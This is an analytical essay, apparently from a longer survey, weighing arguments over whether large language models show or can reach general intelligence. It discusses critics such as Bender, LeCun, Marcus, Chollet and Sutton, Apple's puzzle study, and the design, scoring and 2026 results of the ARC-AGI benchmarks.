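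The table is a much weaker objection to the claim that behavior is evidence of intelligence. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how anyone could detect it. He rejects the Comment's conclusion, but his distinction supports its case on this point. Because the table is impossible, a real system that handles a huge variety of new inputs must have a more efficient method that exploits patterns shared across cases. Critics can deny that this method amounts to intelligence, but they need a reason other than the table. When another commenter pressed Maudlin, he answered that language models prove an unintelligent system with good outputs can fit inside the visible universe. His answer assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

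### How a thing was made

Maudlin also argues, more convincingly, that the origin of a thing is evidence about what it is. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If she learns that people have spent years making convincing imitations, and that some may be in the shop, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, it matters whether a good answer comes from an unaided person, a person with a phone or a network that engineers trained on human writing. Maudlin doesn't regard this as bias in favor of humans. He would more readily credit an alien made of silicon, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did.

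Probability theory gives a way to see how much this matters. A piece of behavior supports the hypothesis that a system is intelligent to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

P(behavior, if the system is intelligent) ÷ P(behavior, if it is not)

A network trained on a vast amount of human conversation would probably produce fluent small talk whether or not it was intelligent, so the ratio for small talk is close to 1. The ratio is much higher for a correct proof of something nobody had proved before, because the network can't have copied it. Olympiad problems fall in between, since each year's problems are new but resemble earlier ones. Maudlin's point therefore removes most of the lowest tier's value as evidence, but only part of the expert tier's.

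The earlier advocates of AGI also noticed that tests designed for people can be misleading when models take them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig observe that when a person passes a law exam, we assume she can also do many related things. A model's pass supports a weaker conclusion, because its developer may have tuned it to the kinds of questions in the exam. Bubeck made a similar point about mock job interviews for software engineers, which GPT-4 passed easily. On Amazon's questions, it beat every human user of the practice website. But the interviews didn't test whether a candidate could form lasting memories, because almost all people can. Even GPT-5 couldn't, so an employer who relied on the interviews would have been badly misled.

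This seems the most damaging objection to the argument from behavior. Even under the same standard, the same test result can support different conclusions about a person and a machine, because in people an exam also gives indirect information about abilities it doesn't test. Chen and colleagues partly answer this by saying that general intelligence doesn't require every ability; people, for example, can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. That may excuse a particular gap, but someone still has to find the gaps by testing one ability after another, because the olympiad medal doesn't reveal them.

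In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) takes the argument from origins further. He points out that people formed the concept of intelligence by studying humans, whose minds they still don't fully understand, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting tokens statistically. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. In his view, anyone claiming AGI would have to show that a system's behavior goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

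No machine could ever meet that requirement, since whatever a machine does results from its mechanism. People couldn't meet it either if neuroscientists fully worked out how the brain produces speech and thought, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody is intelligent. Vannacci also overstates how much is known. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Engineers know the training procedure, but knowing it doesn't reveal what method a trained network uses to solve a particular geometry problem, just as the theory of natural selection doesn't explain how a chess player found a move. Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, but that supports only Maudlin's more modest conclusion that the same behavior may be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine.

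### Does intelligence need a body?

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible without a body. Chen and colleagues regard this as bias, and say people would attribute intelligence to a disembodied alien who communicated by radio, or to a brain in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech without being any less intelligent.

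Daniel Story, writing at Daily Nous, finds something shifty in this reply. Chen and colleagues first describe general intelligence by reference to what humans can do, but call the comparison anthropocentric when critics mention human abilities that involve movement. The alien may well be intelligent, but if controlling a body is among the core cognitive abilities of humans, the alien doesn't have general intelligence in the sense Chen and colleagues began with. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, makes the broader charge that the Comment succeeds only by changing what AGI has historically meant.

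Chen and colleagues could fix the definition by limiting it to non-physical tasks, as Google DeepMind does. Their argument would then be consistent, but its conclusion would not cover physical work such as plumbing.

The example of Hawking is also weaker than it looks, because he became ill at about 21, after a childhood in which he walked, handled objects and learned what happens when things fall. His life shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that someone could acquire it without ever having moved. Will Conner, another commenter, suggests that what matters is receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, which doesn't require a human body. This version of the objection has less force against agents, since a coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, though its environment consists of files and websites.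 It will take experiments, not thought experiments about aliens, to find out whether such feedback can teach a system everything a child learns from dropping a cup.

### Does it need its own goals?

Conner also proposes that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't set independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. But they consider autonomy relevant to moral responsibility, not to intelligence. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

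Conner found this reply too brief, and a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post at Leiter Reports, another philosophy blog, developed the objection. The commenter argues that an answer is intelligent only relative to some goal, and that the goals a calculator serves are its user's. A general system has to cope with open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task, so it must be able to work out what is worth doing. Without that ability it has only a wide range of skills, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever chooses which ones to use. The commenter adds that the Greeks credited their oracle with a divine purpose of its own, and that it merely chose to wait for questions.

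Anyone who thinks intelligence requires goals will deny that a purposeless oracle is intelligent, so the oracle example can't settle the question. A better example for Chen and colleagues is that some patients with certain brain injuries start almost nothing on their own and may sit idle for hours, yet can reason fairly normally when somebody prompts them. Most people would say that these patients have lost their initiative but kept much of their intelligence.

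The objection is more convincing when applied to choosing what to work on. A laboratory assistant asked to measure the strength of an alloy needs a plan, and reasoning models already break problems into subgoals and abandon the ones that fail. But the laboratory's director has to decide whether the alloy is worth studying. A system that could never make such decisions would lack an ability that humans use in science, business and ordinary life, and that would count against it under the Comment's own initial definition.

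Conner's suggestion that language models could never generate their own goals, even in principle, goes beyond the evidence. Another participant at Leiter Reports points to research on "autotelic" agents, which do generate their own goals, and argues that commercial products lack this ability largely because companies choose to leave it out. Companies want systems that behave predictably, and a system that picked its own projects after release would be a serious safety risk. A chatbot's passivity is therefore poor evidence of what the underlying model could do.

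## What do critics say these systems lack?

Many researchers who doubt that language models lead to AGI are concerned more with particular missing mechanisms than with the lack of a body or goals. They point to abilities that people have and that a next-token predictor seems to be built without. Some of these critics think no language model will ever become generally intelligent, while others think only that a language model can't get there alone. Developers can keep adding parts to language models if that is all they need, but if the stronger criticism is right, most of the industry is building the wrong kind of system.

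At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He thought AGI might take "one or two more breakthroughs" and listed what was missing: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further and said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. Kahn presents both men as denying that these models are a path to AGI, but Hassabis's remarks are compatible with an AGI that includes a language model.

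Hassabis has since become more optimistic. At Davos he said AGI was five to ten years away, in June three to five, and in October, speaking to the Wall Street Journal, two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He still expects AGI to differ from today's models by thinking consistently and coming up with original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* mentions his proposed "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only the physics available to Einstein could arrive at general relativity. LeCun's view has changed much less. Both men have a commercial stake in the answer. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models, and Hassabis works for Google, which sells Gemini.

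### Words without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender argues that a language model learns which words go together but not what they mean. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. By noticing which signals tend to follow which, it learns to impersonate one islander well enough to fool the other. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to send. A year later Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", a term that became widely used.

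Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the system models how word forms are distributed in text, and the people testing it read reasoning into the results. She thinks a good score on a finite set of questions can't establish an ability unless someone can also explain how the system gets its answers. People do over-interpret conversation. For example, some users confided in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, even though it used rules such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?"

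Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a language model produces plausible explanations but doesn't test them against reality. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may guess that it rained, then remember the sprinkler and go to check. A language model, they say, only makes the guess, which is plausible because people have written many similar explanations. A model trained only on astrology would produce explanations that were plausible to an astrologer.

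This account of the training is correct, but it doesn't follow that a network trained only on the form of text can represent only form. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to make legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this activity to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The experiment shows that predicting sequences can lead a network to represent whatever produced them. It doesn't show that a chatbot has a similar representation of a kitchen, because Othello is a tiny world with exact rules.

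A current chatbot would give sensible advice to the islander in Bender's thought experiment, who must fend off a bear with sticks, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender could answer that the islander, not the chatbot, gives the advice its meaning. That may be true, but the argument no longer predicts anything the chatbot will fail to do.

The objection about checking answers has held up better. Floridi and colleagues allow that a model can test its answers when engineers connect it to other systems, but say this "only proves the point" that it can't do so alone. A coding agent can check its guesses against something outside the text by running its program. In late 2026 the objection applies mainly to questions where no such check exists, such as why a marriage failed or whether a poem is good.

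### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun's main complaint is that language models lack a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the consequences of its actions. He told the Davos audience that people can plan because they can make such predictions, and that he couldn't imagine a competent agent without this ability.

AMI Labs is developing what LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture. A system that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's design first turns each image into a shorter description and then predicts the next description:

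error = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*x′*)‖²

Here *x* is the camera image before an action *a*, and *x′* is the image afterwards. The encoder *E* produces descriptions of the images, and the predictor *P* estimates how the action will change the description. Training reduces the prediction error, with an extra constraint to prevent the encoder from doing this by giving every image the same description. A robot could then plan by testing many sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

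LeCun's best evidence comes from robots. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). Clumsy hardware explains some of the robots' difficulty, but people operating robots by remote control can do many of the same chores, so much of the problem must be in the software.

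He has also argued since 2023 that errors accumulate when a model generates text one token at a time. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With one error per thousand steps, a model would complete a thousand steps about 37% of the time and ten thousand almost never. The formula described early chatbots well because they rarely went back to fix mistakes. But it leaves out correction, and reasoning models often detect their own mistakes and try again.

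*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. He made a more qualified claim in Seoul, saying that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That is a large exception, because proofs and programs require long plans in which early steps have to anticipate later ones. A general inability to plan therefore can't be what stops these systems from loading a dishwasher. Jo reports that LeCun finds their grasp of physical cause and effect unreliable, which is more defensible than claiming they have none.

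World models, the proposed alternative, are still at an early stage. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on 29 October in which, they say, a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, text is an inefficient source of some kinds of knowledge, but a larger or differently trained language model might still acquire it. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, described a robot study with a 70% success rate. A household robot that failed that often would not sell well. Garrido also proposed pairing a world model with a vision-language-action model, which chooses movements quickly. Engineers often build vision-language-action models on top of language models, so even an AMI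 researcher's plan for factories may include a language model.

### Rules and unfamiliar cases

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticized neural networks since the 1990s for failing on cases unlike their training data. In one early experiment, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. It copied 1010 correctly but tended to turn the odd number 1111 into 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. A person who sees a few of the examples learns the rule "the output is whatever the input is", which works for any number. This rule contains a variable, a symbol that can stand for anything, and Marcus argues that networks don't reliably learn such rules from examples.

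Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming with explicit rules and logic. In an essay quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2025), he calls this combination "neurosymbolic" and says that Amazon, Google DeepMind and perhaps OpenAI were already moving toward it. So despite his reputation, Marcus sees some use in language models, though he thinks they can't reach AGI alone. In December 2025 he told an audience that they were "like a dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*). Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an earlier interview, records Marcus's view that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns". That judgment was premature, given what the models have done since, although much of the later progress came from reasoning training and tools rather than from simply making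 models larger.

One reply is that people don't follow tidy rules either. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* describes human thinking as a collection of messy patterns that come close to a formal world model when they work well. If so, a system's ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that it lacks some special component, because a better collection of patterns might avoid the mistake. This seems right about everyday judgment but is less convincing about long division, where a person who knows the procedure can apply it to numbers nobody has divided before.

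### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that seemed to prove Marcus right. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

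On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to use fewer tokens, even though they had plenty left. They failed at about the same point even when the prompt gave them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and they only had to follow it. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus wrote that the paper had all but destroyed the idea that such models reason reliably.

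Critics soon found problems with the test. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, posted a reply that listed Claude Opus as his co-author. He pointed out that Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving some river-crossing puzzles that were impossible because the boat was too small. He also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit in the permitted output, and that the models' output sometimes gave this as the reason for stopping. When he asked instead for a short program to print the fifteen-disk solution, the models could write it. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

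Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles that summer. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models handled cases with more than a hundred pairs of passengers. But they began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, or 255 moves, even when they could work through it in stages. Limits on output therefore don't fully explain the failures. The models of 2025 had trouble carrying out a long, simple procedure without making a mistake.

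By LeCun's formula, even a model that made one error per thousand moves would almost never finish fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the company Cognizant avoided this problem by giving each move to a fresh copy of a small model and having several copies vote on it. Their system solved twenty disks, over a million moves, without an error. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could have discovered it. But it shows that ordinary software can make an unreliable model reliable, at least when someone can divide the job into steps that are easy to check.

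### What Astra wrote down

ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra worked through the environments of ARC-AGI-3 by building a "dense compact symbolic world model". In one environment, it used a kind of shorthand to record the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and it worked out exactly which control performed which operation. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after arguing for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often to a hostile audience.

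Astra's performance supports Marcus's view of what intelligence requires. The system did well on a hard, unfamiliar problem by writing down explicit symbols and working with them, much as Marcus said a capable system would have to. But its performance also undermines the idea that language models can't do this. If Astra is a neural network that learned in training to write such notes, engineers didn't need to attach a separate symbolic system. The network would have learned to use symbols because they helped, as a child learns to do sums on paper.

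Which conclusion is stronger depends on how Astra works, and OpenAI has revealed little about that, as Marcus complains. Researchers could learn more by preventing Astra from writing notes. If its results collapsed, that would show that Astra relies on the written symbols. This would support Marcus's view that symbols matter, but it wouldn't show that anyone had to program them in. If the results barely changed, the notes might be mostly a by-product of something inside the network.

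Marcus makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Without one, no result could count against the theory, because a failure would show that language models lack symbols and a success would show that symbols work. He calls the robustness of Astra's ability "THE key question" and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, where answers are hard to verify. He also suggests trying Astra on the ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. If Astra builds equally good models of a hospital ward or a family quarrel, he will have been wrong about how far this approach can go.

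### Learning from less

François Chollet's objection concerns the price of a skill. His 2019 paper has a long formula for intelligence, whose core is roughly this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

A system scores well if it handles situations very different from those it has met, and badly if it needed a lot of knowledge or practice to do so. A language model's training lowers its score whether it counts as prior knowledge or as experience. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas a 13-year-old has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. The model needed roughly 100,000 times as much language. Joscha Bach is criticizing the same gap when he complains about training on the whole internet.

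The comparison leaves out everything the child sees. LeCun has estimated in lectures that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes over the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He uses the figure to argue that text is a poor source of information about the world, but it also weakens the claim that children learn from very little. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the byte count may overstate how much there is to learn from it.

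Defenders of language models can also point out that the expensive training happens only once. Afterwards, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and millions of people can use copies of it. By this reasoning, training is more like evolution than childhood, so it would be unfair to count the model's training when comparing it with a child but ignore the evolution behind the child's abilities. Chollet's tests partly allow for this by not counting training, and Astra's high scores on them suggest that a heavily trained model can learn some unfamiliar things quickly.

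Inefficient learning still matters where data are scarce. A model can practice on millions of coding problems because a computer can generate and check them, but it can't make millions of attempts at negotiating the end of a particular strike or running a year-long experiment. If a system needs many examples to learn such things, more computing power won't help much. Hassabis's list at Davos suggests that he too considered this problem unsolved in January.

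### Learning after release

A person in a new job improves with practice, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, considers this a fundamental mistake. In a September 2025 interview, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, while an intelligent agent learns by acting and seeing what happens. He would build a system that learns this way for as long as it runs, with no separate training period.

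Developers can't simply leave training switched on. A network stores its knowledge in shared parameters, so changing them to fit new data can damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues found that a network trained for a long time can also lose the ability to learn. They gave networks thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units. Their results show that standard training methods handle lifelong learning badly, but that neural networks can do better when those methods are changed.

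Ben Goertzel also wants systems that keep learning. In a 2023 paper, he argued that improving language models step by step was not a practical route to human-level AGI, but that they could form a significant part of such a system. Sutton is more pessimistic because he thinks starting from imitation is a mistake. The reasoning models described earlier complicate his case because they first learn to imitate and then improve by the trial and error he recommends, although they stop learning when training ends.

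For now, developers mostly rely on searchable notes, which are enough for an agent to remember that a customer wants her invoices on Fridays. Notes work much less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A mechanic who has listened to thousands of engines can hear when one is about to fail, but she couldn't teach this in a memo. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each new version can learn from how people used the last one. This is a slow form of continual learning across a company's products, but it doesn't help an agent that has to learn how a particular factory works within a few days.

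Even if the technical problems are solved, companies have reasons not to change a model's parameters after release. They test a model before releasing it, and the tests mean less if the model can change afterwards. A system that learned from its users would also learn their mistakes and perhaps their secrets. Continual learning is therefore one of the more serious gaps in late 2026, but no known principle prevents a language model from having it.

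### Is AGI mathematically impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further than any of these critics and argue that no machine of any design will ever achieve AGI. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and that mathematics can only partially model such systems. They conclude that a computer can't reproduce human intelligence, because it can only run mathematical models.

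The argument's central technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average across many individuals. Landgrebe and Smith's example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so mean wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If each player starts with $100, mean wealth after a hundred rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

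Machine learning normally assumes that a system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic, so future data will always differ from past data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. They also answer two common objections. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They correctly point out that the theorem assumes a fixed function and doesn't show that training will find the right network. The second is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They answer that nobody could ever measure the initial state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles, and that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through an unpredictable world.

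Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion doesn't follow. A lack of guarantees doesn't make something impossible, and people have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past either. They say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so they need to show why a machine would require one. Engineers can't predict turbulent air exactly, but autopilots fly through it by reacting to what happens. Even if a perfect simulation of one brain reproduced only a single path through life, it would still do what a person does.

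The gamble doesn't show that learning is hopeless either. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule behind it never changes, and a program could learn that rule by watching a few hundred rounds. It could then calculate that the best long-term strategy is to stake a quarter of one's wealth each time. A win and a loss would then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and after a hundred rounds the typical player would have about $186 instead of 50 cents. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack such regular patterns. But people also learn from patterns, so they couldn't learn in a world without any.

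Landgrebe and Smith admit that flaws in benchmarks don't prove their thesis, but they predict that machines won't be able to cope with token sequences absent from their training material. They call this "already obvious" from Apple's puzzles. Those puzzles are weak support, because some had no solution and models could write programs for others that they failed to finish step by step. AI systems also helped to produce several correct proofs of open conjectures in 2026, and those proofs were token sequences absent from the training material.

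## Can they solve unfamiliar problems?

A proof of an open conjecture is new, but the model that finds it has already trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to separate learning from memory, so what a system has read should not help it much. The tests reflect his definition of AGI, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. On the third and latest version, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

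### Puzzles on a colored grid

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each puzzle has a few examples, typically three, each a pair of grids whose squares come in ten colors. The player has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Suppose the first grid shows green lines winding across a black background, and the second shows the same lines, but with the black squares they completely enclose turned yellow. Most people would see the rule in seconds, and would also see that a loop with a gap encloses nothing. The puzzles require only ideas that children have by about age four, such as "object" and "inside". Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

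*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024, even though language models grew enormously in those years. Scores then climbed quickly, in large part because of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The best models now score about 95% on it.

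Chollet and colleagues suspect that preparation explains part of this progress. The puzzle files store colors as numbers, and the foundation's prompt doesn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the numbers. Yet in its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the puzzles' color code. Its training data presumably included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until few of the hidden puzzles are really new to it. Chollet calls this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company article quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He and his colleagues can't tell whether the preparation was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

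### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a 64-by-64 grid of squares, and the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts. In the prompt, a model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar conventions, such as green meaning "go".

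In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that a small picture in the top left corner is the target, and that the container's direction decides which part gets painted. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from the first half of 2026 failed at it. Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about sand or flooding. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory in the second level, where it no longer worked.

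The foundation had 486 members of the public play 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. This is true of people collectively, but a typical person does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games. Even a game that only one person in five can finish has a 62% chance of qualifying when ten people try it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

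### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete each level:

level score = the smaller of (*h* ÷ *a*)² and 1.15

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took, and *h* is the median for people who completed the level on their first try at the game. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't count. If *h* is 30 for a level of the paint game, an AI that needs 40 actions scores (30 ÷ 40)² = 56%, and one that needs 60 scores 25%. The official test stops a system at five times the human number, so an AI that hasn't finished after 150 actions scores zero on that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the sixth carries 6/21 of the weight, so a system that completes only the first five can't score more than 71%.

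The foundation counts actions because a program can win many levels without understanding them. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) built a program that maps the screens it has reached and systematically explores from them, without any learning. On an early set of six games, it typically solved 30 of the 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time. Squaring the ratio gives this kind of search little credit.

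*momom2's shortform* calls the result "basically p-hacking" because the formula favors people and punishes any AI that is slightly worse. The complaint is partly right, since the human number leaves out everyone who gave up on the level, while an AI that gives up gets zero. A score of 1% doesn't mean that a model has a hundredth of a person's ability. But the early models often got stuck on the first or second level, so even a gentler formula would have given them low scores. The score is also capped, so it can't show how far a system surpasses people.

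### From below 1% to 100%

The table shows how scores on the hidden games changed during 2026. A harness is the software that runs the test. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The other kind of harness uses a company's own features to preserve a model's reasoning from one move to the next. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

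| Month | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

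Open-weight models, which anyone can download, score far lower. The best one on ARC Prize's list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 5.8% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. But DeepSeek's result is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July, so the best open-weight model may be only a few months behind.

Open models do much better inside software written for these games. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports scoring 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's annual contest with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model, running on a single graphics card. His agents test a guess about the rules with a few moves, then record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. Tufa Labs, which won the contest with 72.6% on a separate hidden set, had led at mid-year with a small open model that plays by writing and running code, according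 to ARC Prize.

The foundation doesn't treat such results as measurements of the model, because people who know the test have put some of their own intelligence into the software. It gives the example of a harness from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. A purpose-built harness may therefore help only with the games its designers had in mind, though Frieder's result on hidden games suggests that a more flexible one can help with others.

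### Why Astra has two scores

With the standard harness, a model keeps its visible replies from move to move, including any notes, but loses the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI also found in July that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record of past moves passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so at most about 42 screens would fit, but a single hard level can take a person 50 moves.

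OpenAI's engineers let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

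ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses. The well-known 37-point gap, between 62.7% and 99.9%, compares scores at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Two settings lower, at "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9% respectively. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard harness but still 96.7% with the other. That last result is odd if preserved reasoning explains the whole difference, since a model that hardly reasons has little to preserve. Better summaries of earlier moves may matter just as much.

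The lower number measures whether a model can learn a game when it remembers only what it chose to write down, under the same conditions as its rivals. The higher one measures how well it learns with memory features that any paying customer can switch on. Chollet accepts both as fair. He allows general settings that everyone can use, provided the company reports them along with the cost, but he objects to a harness built for the benchmark (his reply is in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

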